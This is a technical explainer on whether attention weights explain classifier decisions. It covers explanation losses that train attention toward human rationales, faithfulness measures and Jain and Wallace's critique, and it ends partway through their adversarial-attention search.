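# Training attention with an explanation loss, and whether attention maps explain a classifier's decisions

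## Attention weights and what it means to explain a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a film review or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers contain attention, a step that gives each part of the input a non-negative weight and combines the parts in proportion to those weights. Developers often display the weights over the corresponding words or image regions as an attention map, and people commonly take the map's darkest parts as the reason for the decision. Some developers also train the weights toward a chosen target, such as the words a human annotator marked as the reason for a label. To do this, they add an explanation loss, a training term that grows with the distance between the weights and the target. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a decision, with or without such training.

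### From a review to a prediction

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones and receives the review "The film was dull". An embedding table first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. An encoder then turns these into a second set of vectors, $h_1$ to $h_4$, one per word, and usually mixes in information from the other words along the way. Attention operates on this second set. In the notation of Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, slightly simplified, the remaining steps are:

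$$e_t = \phi(h_t, Q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The function $\phi$ scores each vector by comparing it with a query $Q$. In question answering, the query is an encoding of the question. A model that classifies a single text has no question, so it uses learned parameters instead. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that are all positive and sum to 1. The third multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds up the results. The last multiplies that sum by learned parameters $\theta$ and converts the result into a probability.

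The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The last column gives $\theta \cdot h_t$, the evidence in each word's vector. Negative values favour the negative class.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| film | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| was | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| dull | 3 | 0.81 | −4 |

The weighted evidence adds up to 0.11 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 4, or about −3.2, which gives a probability of 0.96 that the review is negative. The attention map would show "dull" in dark shading and the other words almost blank. The map is informative here only because the vector with the large weight also holds strong evidence. If the weight of 0.81 fell on "was", the map would shade that word just as darkly, even though it would contribute nothing.

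### What a weight refers to

The meaning of a weight on "dull" depends on the encoder. For contrast, Jain and Wallace included a simple encoder that processes each word's embedding separately. Its vector for "dull" carries information only about "dull", so a weight on the vector is a weight on the word.

Most text classifiers in the early dispute used a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). It processes the text once from each end, updating a state at every word. The vector for a word joins the two states at that position. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used a similar two-way encoder and described each vector as containing information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby. In "The film was not dull", the vector at "dull" can therefore contain the negation. Tutek and Šnajder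 (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that the weight therefore applies to the word in its context. They add that classification gives a network no incentive to retain information about the input word, so a heavily weighted position may hold little information about the word there. The model is still easy to inspect in one respect, because it has a single attention layer that produces one set of weights per review, and everything the prediction uses passes through one weighted sum.

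That is no longer true of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for translation. It drops the recurrent encoder and builds the word vectors with attention itself. Each layer derives a query, a key and a value from every position. It scores the query of one position against the keys of all positions, and the softmax of those scores gives the weights for summing the values:

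$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Every position has its own query, so a text of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) yields 20 sets of weights. Each layer repeats the computation in several parallel units, the heads, which have their own learned parameters. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Residual connections also add the input of each step to its output, which gives information a route around the attention weights.

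Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the text encoder BERT, whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A text of 20 tokens therefore produces 2,880 sets of attention weights, compared with one in the BiLSTM. BERT also puts a special classification token (CLS), which stands for no word, in front of every input. The CLS vector takes in information from the other positions layer by layer, and the final classification step uses only this vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes encoder classification this way, but it also cites a finding by Behrendt and colleagues that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the CLS vector discards.

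Getting one attention map from such a model requires choosing among these sets of weights. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech and used the CLS query's weights in a given head of a given layer. In a variant, they averaged the weights over the queries of all positions.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used square patches of an image in place of words. They turned the pixels of each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a standard transformer with a classification token in front. An image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attention map shades these patches, often by the last layer's weights from the classification token. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, cautions that these raw weights give only a partial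 view of how information flows through the network.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how well it agrees with human judgment or convinces people.

Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily faithful comes from an added text generator, which learns from human-written explanations to produce a reason for each decision. The text may persuade readers without matching the classifier's computation. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose many negative reviews in the training data came from one website and ended in the same signature. If the classifier relies on the signature and the map highlights it, the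 map is faithful, but most readers would find the signature an absurd reason to call a film bad. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise points out that a model can solve a task with a valid but unintuitive algorithm, and that a correct account of that algorithm will not look plausible.

The distinction between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and call this possibly the worst case. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. In another of their examples, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking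 maps would accompany correct outputs, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the classifier works.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgment kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Tutek and Šnajder, however, define a faithful attention distribution as one that puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would judge relevant, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

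Without human judges, a test needs some assumption about what it is for a model to reason one way and not another. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

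They think these are nearly impossible to satisfy in full, and that a determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample to a method. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree.

### The standard measures

The usual deletion tests rest on the assumption of independent contributions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two of them for a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, meaning the parts of an input that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Write $m(x)$ for the model's confidence in the class it predicted and $r$ for the highlighted words:

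$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, and lower is better. We can compute both for the earlier film review, with the simple encoder whose vectors do not depend on neighbouring words. Without "dull", the softmax spreads the weight over the other three words and confidence in the negative class falls from 0.96 to 0.43, so comprehensiveness is 0.53. With "dull" alone, confidence rises to 0.98, so sufficiency is −0.02. Slightly negative values also occur in real classifiers, and Muscato and colleagues report one of −0.036.

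Attention weights are continuous, so researchers have to choose how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-weighted words as human rationales contain on average in that dataset, or average the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Deleting words can also leave unnatural text, such as "The film was", and part of any drop in confidence may come from that unnaturalness.

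Two other measures score words one at a time, and attention weights can be compared against them. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the model's output when one word is removed, here 0.53 for "dull" and about 0.01 for "film". Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input representation changes slightly. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights held fixed.

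Separate scores measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with the human rationale. For IoU F1, the evaluator divides the number of words that a highlighted passage and an annotated passage share by the total number of words they cover together, counts a result above 0.5 as a match, and combines precision and recall over the matches. Token F1 combines precision and recall word by word. If an annotator marked "was dull" and the model highlighted only "dull", the overlap is one word out of two. That is exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a match, but token F1 is 0.67.

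DeYoung and colleagues' own results show that a method can do better on one kind of score and worse on the other. They compared attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention ranked the annotators' words higher than LIME did in five of the seven datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness in all seven. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for a random ranking.

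### How attention maps came to serve as explanations

Attention was introduced to help neural machine translation with long sentences, which earlier systems translated badly because they compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Bahdanau and colleagues let their system reweight all source positions for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a grid, in which "zone" lined up with "Area" in the phrase "European Economic Area", and called this an intuitive way to inspect the alignment. A bilingual reader can check such an alignment. Researchers also began displaying the weights of classifiers, including models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, where there is no translation to check against. In 2016 Li and colleagues, quoted by Jain and Wallace, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Vaswani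 and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the transformer. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight a direct indication of how important each feature vector is. Even if that is right, a vector's importance may not be the importance of the word at its position, because the encoder can mix in context from other words.

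Jain and Wallace argue that standard attention weights do not explain predictions, because the weights agree poorly with other measures of importance and very different weights can give the same output. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that attention can explain, depending on the model, the test and the kind of explanation someone wants. They describe what it offers as "an explanation; not the explanation". Other researchers propose improving attention as an explanation by training it on human rationales. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the dispute in *Is Attention Explanation?* and judged this approach promising where explanations must be plausible as well as faithful.

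A fourth view is that a model's architecture can guarantee faithful explanations. DeYoung and colleagues treat a model as faithful by construction if one part selects a snippet of the input and a separate part makes the prediction from that snippet alone. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same tests as any other claim. The debate has since spread to images, where *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes it as ongoing. Much of it is about whether steering the attention weights changes what a classifier relies on, and whether a transformer's weights measure an input's contribution at all. The camps also disagree about how much an explanation's agreement with people should count in its favour.

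## How an explanation loss trains attention

A classifier normally learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a classification loss, $L_{cls}$, which shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct labels. To train the attention weights as well, a developer adds a second term:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda L_{expl}$$

The explanation loss, $L_{expl}$, measures the distance between the attention weights $A$ and a target distribution $H$, the weights the designer wants. The constant $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much this distance counts relative to the classification loss. *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for images, and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses it for text. Only training requires the target; the finished classifier computes its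 own attention weights from unmarked input.

### Origins

Supervised attention began in machine translation, where attention at first did a poor job of aligning the translation with the source. *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an alignment error rate of 54 for attention in Chinese-to-English translation, against 30 for conventional alignment software. The software can use the translated word to find its source, whereas attention has to pick source words before the system has produced that word. Liu and colleagues therefore used conventional alignment models to guide the training of the attention weights. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah added the distance between the attention weights and known alignments to the training objective in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), and both alignment and translation improved. In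 text classification, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) credits a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues with using human rationales to supervise attention.

In *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020) guided attention heads for a different purpose, to speed up pre-training. Earlier studies had found that many heads in trained models follow simple patterns with no linguistic content. About 40 percent of BERT's heads, for instance, just attend to special tokens such as the separators between passages. Deshpande and Narasimhan wrote such patterns as target matrices. In the "next token" matrix, row $p$ has a 1 in column $p+1$ and zeros elsewhere, so each token should attend only to the one after it. In their main setup, they guided half the heads in every layer. One of these was guided to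 the next token, one to the previous token and the others to the first token of the text.

The guided models learned much faster. After a day of training, the loss of a 16-layer model at predicting masked words had fallen from 11 to 2.5, while the same model without guidance was still at 6.5. The patterns for neighbouring tokens mattered most. Leaving them out raised the loss after 100,000 steps from 2.99 to 7.74. The technique was not meant for explanation, but Rigotti and colleagues adapted it for that purpose, using targets that record which parts of an image contain which concepts.

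### Measuring the distance

The attention weights form a table with one row per query and one column per input element. The Frobenius norm, written $\|\cdot\|_F$, expresses the size of such a table as one number: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. This is the ordinary length of a vector, computed as if the rows stood end to end. Both Deshpande and Narasimhan and Rigotti and colleagues use the square of the norm, so the root drops out:

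$$\|A-H\|_F^2 = \sum_i \sum_j (A_{ij} - H_{ij})^2$$

Suppose two queries have the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), and their targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The differences are −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.34. Mean squared error divides this sum by the number of entries, which is four, to give 0.085. If all tables are the same size, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor, and adjusting λ can compensate for it. But texts vary in length, so taking the mean gives each token in a long text less influence.

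Cross-entropy and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence treat a row of weights as a probability distribution. Let $a$ be one row of $A$ and $h$ the matching row of $H$. (The $h_t$ in the earlier formulas were word vectors; here $h_i$ is a target weight.) Then:

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_i h_i \log a_i, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i h_i \log \frac{h_i}{a_i} = \text{CE} + \sum_i h_i \log h_i$$

The last sum depends only on the target, which training does not change, so the two losses have the same gradient. Both grow without limit as the attention weight on a target token approaches zero, whereas the squared error between two distributions never exceeds 2. Muscato and colleagues also tried the reverse divergence, in which $a$ and $h$ swap places. It is infinite if the target is zero on any token that receives attention, so the target needs positive weight on every token.

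*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares six losses, including mean absolute error, which Ferreira and colleagues also use, and an order loss. The order loss falls to zero once every marked token has at least as much weight as the highest-weighted unmarked token. Joshi and colleagues consider it especially useful when some of the marks are wrong, because it does not push every marked token's weight as high as possible.

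### From the loss to the scores

The weights have to stay positive and sum to 1, so training changes them through the scores $s_j$ that enter the softmax. The gradient for a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. Gradient descent moves the score in the opposite direction. Raising one score increases that token's weight and reduces all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

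where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives the gradient for any loss on the weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} - \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right)$$

For squared error, the derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $2(a_i - h_i)$, and substituting it gives:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = 2a_j\left[(a_j - h_j) - \sum_i a_i(a_i - h_i)\right]$$

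For cross-entropy, the derivative is $-h_i/a_i$. The factor $a_j$ in front cancels the denominator, and because the target weights sum to 1, only a simple difference remains:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j - h_j$$

An example with four tokens shows how much this cancellation matters. The attention weights are $a = (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05)$ and the target is $h = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$, so most of the attention is on the first token when all of it should be on the last two. The table gives each loss, summed over the tokens, and its gradient with respect to each score.

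| Loss | Value | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (target) | Token 4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.935 | 0.301 | −0.114 | −0.094 | −0.094 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.996 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Absolute error | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

A descent step raises any score whose gradient is negative. Under squared error, the second token's score rises by more than the scores of the two targets, although its own target weight is zero. This happens because the bracket in the formula subtracts the attention-weighted average error, 0.485 here, from each token's error. The second token has 0.2 too much weight, which is less than the average error, so the quickest way to reduce the loss includes moving weight from the first token to the second. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of both unmarked tokens and raises only the targets' scores.

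After three steps of size 1 applied directly to the scores, the two targets together have 0.56 of the weight under cross-entropy and 0.20 under squared error. The second token's weight rises at first under both losses because the first token loses so much weight. Since λ multiplies all the gradients equally, a larger λ would speed up training with squared error but would not reverse the direction of the second token's gradient.

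The gap widens when attention starts out almost entirely on the wrong tokens. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and the target is the second one. The gradient for the target's score is −0.999 under cross-entropy and about −0.004 under squared error. Squared error is near its maximum of 2 here, yet it barely moves the scores. Such cases may arise when a developer adds this loss to a pre-trained model, since many heads concentrate on special tokens.

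Squared error can still work. Deshpande and Narasimhan's squared-error guidance loss converged faster than the language-modelling loss, and they reduced its weight linearly to zero over training. But they started from untrained models, whose heads had not yet concentrated attention on any token. For a classifier that starts from a pre-trained model, cross-entropy or KL divergence seems the safer default.

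### Marks that do not sum to 1

Annotators usually produce a mask, with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for every other token. If they mark five tokens, the mask sums to 5, and no attention distribution can match it because attention weights sum to 1. Ferreira and colleagues divide the mask by the number of marked tokens so that it also sums to 1. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the squared error between the attention weights and the raw mask.

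The raw mask leads to the same optimum. Let $m$ be a mask with $k$ marked tokens, and let $S$ be the total attention on them. Expanding the squares gives:

$$\sum_i (a_i - m_i)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - 2S + k \;\geq\; \frac{S^2}{k} - 2S + k$$

The inequality holds because numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The right-hand side falls as $S$ rises towards 1, so the loss is lowest when all the attention is on the marked tokens and each gets $1/k$. Squared error against a raw mask therefore trains attention to spread evenly over the marked words. If someone marked "was painfully dull", the loss pushes the attention on each word towards a third, even if "was" contributes nothing to the prediction.

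The loss at this optimum is $(k-1)^2/k$, which is 0.5 for two marked words and 3.2 for five. A high loss may therefore only mean that the annotators marked many words. Training also takes a different path to the optimum. In the four-token example, the raw mask (0, 0, 1, 1) gives gradients of about (0.371, −0.094, −0.139, −0.139). The second token's score still rises, but now by less than the targets' scores.

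In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) use binary cross-entropy against the raw mask. This loss scores each token separately, adding $-\log a_i$ for a marked token and $-\log(1-a_i)$ for an unmarked one. It too is lowest when attention is spread evenly over the marked tokens and is zero elsewhere.

### Where the target comes from

The most specific targets come from people who mark the evidence in each training example. This is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the work. One is to annotate only part of the training set, chosen at random or by a rule such as taking the examples on which an ordinary classifier is least confident. The other is to list relevant words for the whole task and mark them wherever they occur. A list takes less work, but it ignores context, so it marks "dull" as evidence even in "a dull ache of longing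 runs through this wonderful film".

Attention targets can come from domain knowledge instead of annotators. For models of program code, *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) takes its targets from syntax and guides attention heads towards identifiers, operators or whole statements such as a method signature.

When several people mark the same text, they often disagree, and the designer has to decide what to do with the differences. Suppose three annotators read "The film was painfully dull". All three mark "dull", two mark "painfully" and one marks "film". The usual ways of combining their marks, each scaled to sum to 1, give different targets:

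| Rule | film | painfully | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all (intersection) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marked by a majority | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marked by anyone (union) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| In proportion to the marks (soft) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first three are hard targets, because each word is either in or out. Only the soft target shows that the annotators agreed more about "dull" than about "film". Muscato and colleagues argue for soft targets in hate speech detection, where a minority reading may be reasonable. Kamp and colleagues found that the union mostly improved classification more than the intersection did on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Another way to make a soft target is to average the marks and pass the averages through a softmax, as in the HateXplain paper. The softmax gives some weight to words that nobody marked.

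Examples without any marked words need separate treatment. If the target is an all-zero mask, the squared error is $\sum_i a_i^2$, which is lowest when attention is uniform over the whole text. The loss would then train the model to spread its attention on every unannotated example. Eilertsen and colleagues avoid this by applying the explanation loss only to posts that are labelled offensive or hateful and have at least one marked word. The loss therefore does not directly train attention on harmless posts, although that attention can still change because the model uses the same parameters for all inputs.

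### Which weights to supervise, and how strongly

In a transformer, the designer also has to choose which of the many sets of attention weights to train, and the choice is partly arbitrary. Kamp and colleagues supervise the last layer because it is closest to the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues also use the last layer and average its heads. Eilertsen and colleagues chose head 7 of layer 8 (counting both from 0) after trials in which the choice hardly mattered. Across six layers and all 12 heads of layer 8, the overlap with human rationales (IoU F1) stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. This suggests that the loss can produce a human-looking map in almost any head, whatever that head contributed before.

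Ferreira and colleagues also supervised attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers to estimate how much each input token reaches the output. This target involves every layer at once and was much harder to meet. Low values of λ were enough to reduce the explanation loss for last-layer attention, but rollout required higher values. With both methods, the classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell, and it rose more with rollout.

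Published values of λ are hard to compare. Deshpande and Narasimhan tried 1, 10 and 100 and picked the value that made the two losses similar in size at the start of training. Kamp and colleagues add the losses, which is equivalent to a λ of 1. Eilertsen and colleagues use 10, but they average the squared error over the tokens, so for a post of 20 tokens their λ is equivalent to 0.5 on the summed error.

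Most designers therefore try several values of λ and look at both losses. Rigotti and colleagues did so on aPY, a dataset of everyday objects with labelled attributes such as "wheel" and "furry". As λ went from 0 to 5, the mean squared error on the concepts fell from 0.246 to 0.060. Accuracy stayed between 60.1 and 61.5 percent, although the classification loss rose from 0.148 to 0.173. So a large λ may make classification worse without a visible drop in accuracy.

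A designer who selects λ by classification performance alone may end up with a model that has hardly learned the target. Ferreira and colleagues found this with rollout, and so they also tried a version without a fixed λ:

$$\min L_{cls} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{expl} \leq b$$

The bound $b$ was set close to the lowest explanation loss that a model reached when trained on that loss alone. The classifier has to reach this bound, so any conflict between the explanation loss and classification worsens its predictions.

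### What the loss leaves free

The explanation loss depends only on the attention weights. Its gradient passes through the attention scores to the query and key projections and to the earlier layers that supply their inputs. Only the classification loss trains the value projection in that layer and everything after it.

How much the explanation loss constrains the classifier depends on the encoder. The simple encoder processes each word separately, so if all its attention is on "dull", no other word can affect the prediction, and the loss controls which words the classifier uses. With a BiLSTM, the vector at "dull" can also carry information from the rest of the text. In the earlier example of negative reviews that share a website's signature, the encoder can copy the signature into the vector at "dull", which the final step uses to make the prediction. The attention weights then match the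 human rationale exactly and the explanation loss is zero, but the classifier still relies on the signature.

A transformer has even more ways to bypass the supervised attention. If a developer supervises one head in BERT-base, the other 143 remain unsupervised, and the residual connections carry information around all 144 heads. If the supervised head's value vectors are close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the output, however sensible its attention map looks.

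Deshpande and Narasimhan's guided models show that a reader of individual attention maps can badly underestimate what a model can do. They tested whether any single head linked a mention such as "her" to the person it refers to. The best head succeeded in 68 percent of cases in the unguided model, 28 percent with half the heads guided, and 21 percent with all of them guided. In an untrained model, the best head scored 50 percent. Yet both guided models predicted masked words better than the unguided one, with validation losses of 2.29 and 2.31 against 2.47. The test covered only single heads, so the guided models may have tracked these references through several heads together or in other layers.

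Ferreira and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers of film reviews. They measured how often a method ranks a marked token above an unmarked one, where 50 percent is chance. Supervising last-layer attention raised the score of the last-layer weights from 35.6 to 78.6. They then applied DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers to the final prediction. Its score was 58.5 without the explanation loss and 58.4 with it. They conclude that the model had met the target in the last layer while the lower layers kept using unmarked words as before.

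## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

Developers who add an explanation loss usually assume that attention weights show what a classifier relied on. Two studies from 2019 tested whether this holds for ordinary attention, which learns from the class labels alone, and both found that it often does not. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, then changed the weights to see whether the output changed. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the most heavily weighted parts of a document and recorded how often the decision changed.

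### Two requirements

Jain and Wallace argue that if the darkest words on an attention map are responsible for the prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Different weights should also lead to a different output, because otherwise the alternative map would explain the prediction just as well.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier attended strongly to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They then constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. The two maps suggest that different words decided the same output, so they cannot both be right.

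To see how common such cases are, they trained models on seven two-class datasets, whose texts range from single sentences to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also included question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models used a BiLSTM encoder. They compared these with models that used the simple encoder from the earlier example, which they call the averaging encoder.

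### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1. The table shows the average τ between attention weights and gradient importance, and between attention weights and leave-one-out importance. Entries with two values give one for each class.

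| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
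| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN (question answering) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On SST, a τ of 0.39 means attention and gradients put about 70 percent of word pairs in the same order. With the averaging encoder, they agree on about 85 percent. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention agrees with gradients on about 55 percent of pairs, which is hardly better than chance. The averaging encoder classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but did much worse at question answering.

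On the anemia dataset, the correlation was statistically significant for every document, but this is little evidence that it was strong, because even a weak correlation is significant in a document of over 2,000 words.

A more serious problem is that most words in a long text hardly affect the prediction, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. Kendall's τ nevertheless counts a pair such as "the" and "of" as heavily as a pair that includes "waste". Jain and Wallace acknowledge this and reply with two comparisons. Noise from these words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet these agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the inference dataset. The noise should also affect the averaging encoder, but the correlation between its attention weights and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher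 than the BiLSTM's.

These comparisons make it unlikely that noise accounts for the whole gap, but they don't show how well attention picks out the few most important words, where Jain and Wallace concede that agreement could be strong. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) consider Kendall's τ misleading for this reason and use Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and so depends mostly on the largest ones. They found an average correlation of 0.72 between gradients and the attention weights of an ordinary LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.16 on one of the question answering tasks. They trained their own models, so the choice of measure may not explain all of the difference from Jain and Wallace's results. Still, in some datasets attention and gradients seem to agree on the top words while disagreeing about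 the rest. People mostly look at the darkest words in an attention map, so in those datasets a τ of 0.1 understates the agreement that matters to them.

The test also depends on the measures attention is compared with. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they say that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the comparison with five newer methods. For a BiLSTM on film review sentences, attention had a τ of 0.11 to 0.14 with each method, while the five methods had a τ of 0.44 to 0.97 with one another. Some of these methods share much of their computation, which inflates the upper end. But LIME does not use gradients, and its agreement with the other four, at 0.44 to 0.50, was still well above attention's.

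On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the newer methods mostly disagreed with each other as well. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, but had a τ of only 0.04 on the film review sentences. In one of those sentences, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ between methods was 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation. That seems right for transformers, because there is no agreed ranking for attention to match, but the BiLSTM result on single sentences is harder to dismiss.

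### Different weights, same output

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights among the words of each text and recomputed the output, keeping the encoder's word vectors and everything else the same. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output.

They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), which adds up the differences between two sets of class probabilities and halves the total:

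$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two classes, the TVD is the change in the probability of either class. In the earlier example of "The film was dull", the simple encoder gave a probability of 0.96 that the review was negative. If "dull" and "film" swap weights, that probability falls to 0.51. The TVD is therefore 0.45, so this model's prediction clearly depends on its attention weights.

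With the BiLSTMs, by contrast, shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Shuffling has little effect when the weights are nearly equal, so Jain and Wallace plotted the changes against the largest weight in each text. Many texts with a large top weight still showed almost no change.

Shuffling tries only random alternatives. Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged, which they call adversarial attention. For the difference between two attention distributions, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

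$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

Unlike the KL divergence, the JSD is symmetric and always finite. If the two distributions put weight on entirely different words, then $m$ is half of $\alpha_1$ wherever $\alpha_1$ is positive, and the same holds for $\alpha_2$. Both KL terms then equal $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the maximum JSD for a text of any length.

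The search looks for $k$ alternative distributions at once:

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat{y}^{(i)}, \hat{y}) \leq \epsilon$$

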